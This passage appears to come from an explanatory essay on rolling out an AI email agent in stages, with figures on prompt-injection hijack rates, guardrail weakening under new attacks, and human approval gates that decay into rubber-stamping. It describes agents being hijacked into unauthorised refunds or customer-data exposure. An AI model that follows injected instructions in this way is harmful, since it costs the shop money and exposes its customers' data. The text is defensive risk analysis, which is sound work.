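Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in phases so that it could monitor risks while preparing controls, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated*. IMDA describes a gradual rollout at X0PA, a recruitment software company. X0PA's agents match and rank candidates, but recruiters keep control of shortlisting and the final choice. IMDA does not report error or attack rates for the rollout.

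Nobody appears to have published a study comparing staged and immediate deployment of AI agents. Such a study would be difficult because successful attacks on any one operator are rare and can go unnoticed. The case for stages therefore depends mainly on reasoning about exposure and on the value of testing each layer of defense before relying on it.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of staging can point out that delay uses a lot of staff time to avoid small expected losses. Suppose the agent would save two minutes of staff time on each email. At 5,000 emails a day, each month of delay would mean 5,000 more hours of staff work. With no safeguards, the shop would expect 0.45 hijacks in that month. If each led to a £30 refund, the expected loss would be £13.50, which is too little to justify 5,000 hours of work.

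This argument is largely right for small refunds, and the shop should move through those stages quickly for them. It fails for customer data, because one hijack of an agent with broad access could expose 40,000 addresses. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. That advice seems too cautious for a £30 refund but about right for the customer list.

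The stages also needn't take long. Planted attacks can provide most of the security evidence within days, and the agent could process 3,000 emails in six days if the shop gave it 500 a day. From stage 3, its drafts save staff some time. The early stages can also provide part of the 30 days of baseline data that the AWS and SANS guidance recommends. Help Net Security notes that refusing unlisted tool calls by default works even before the baseline is complete.

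### Whether better models make stages unnecessary

The Decoder suggested in July that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, and Anthropic's August results support that. If attacks almost never succeed, a staged release might give the shop little extra protection from them.

Claude's Chrome extension took almost four months to reach all paid plans, but Anthropic has moved faster with a newer product that uses the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced a built-in browser that would be on by default and reach Pro, Max and Team subscribers within about a week. The extension, however, is off by default for Enterprise customers and still asks before certain irreversible or costly actions, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

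An operator that builds its own agent can't assume it will get these near-zero rates. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded 3.8% of the time in the August browser test. Even a rate of 0.3% would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. Opus 4.5's results also show how much a score can change when the attacks improve.

A better model doesn't correct a faulty permission. If the shop's software returns the wrong customer's order, the agent may email it to a stranger even when no one is attacking it, so the shop needs the stage 3 checks whichever model it uses. Since the gates depend on evidence, a more robust model should pass them sooner, which justifies shortening the stages but not skipping them.

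### Whether gates become paperwork

A manager who has promised a launch date is unlikely to refuse approval. Teams tend to loosen thresholds when an agent narrowly misses them, and after a few routine approvals nobody reads the evidence. *VeriWeave Govern* warns that sending too many low-risk cases to human reviewers leads teams to bypass the gate or approve mechanically. A gate that nobody takes seriously may be worse than none, because the approval makes an untested agent look safe.

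The shop can reduce this danger by having only four gates and writing down each pass mark before the test. A program can count how many planted refunds staff refused, which leaves less to negotiate than asking whether the agent is ready. Automatic demotion also helps, because it works even if the person who signed off was careless.

IMDA treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Similarly, if the agent passes every one of the shop's gates at the first attempt, the planted attacks may be too easy. None of this will help if nobody at the company can delay a launch, in which case the company would do better to keep the agent's permissions narrow permanently.

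### Whether layers create false confidence

The estimate of one harmful outcome in six years is less precise than it sounds because it is the product of several guesses. Adding layers can also lead people to take more risk. An owner who believes the estimate might raise the refund limit. Staff might approve refunds more readily because they assume the guardrail has already removed the bad ones, which would make the 50% figure for reviewers too optimistic.

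This is the most serious of the four objections, and the browser results support it. The shop's guardrail would let through about 95% of hijacks instead of 30% if new attacks weakened it as much as they weakened Anthropic's 2025 safeguards. Expected harm would triple, from 0.0135 to 0.043 harmful outcomes a month, without any visible change in the agent.

The shop can still use the calculation to see which assumptions matter, as long as it doesn't treat the result as a forecast. It should also work out what would happen if every layer except the permissions failed. Suppose all 15 hostile emails hijack the agent, the guardrail misses every one and staff approve whatever they see. With the permissions in place, only one in five hijacks would do harm, so the shop would make three bad refunds in the month and lose £90. The loss stays that small only because the agent can't reach the whole customer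 list, so no stage should give it that access, however well the other layers perform in tests.
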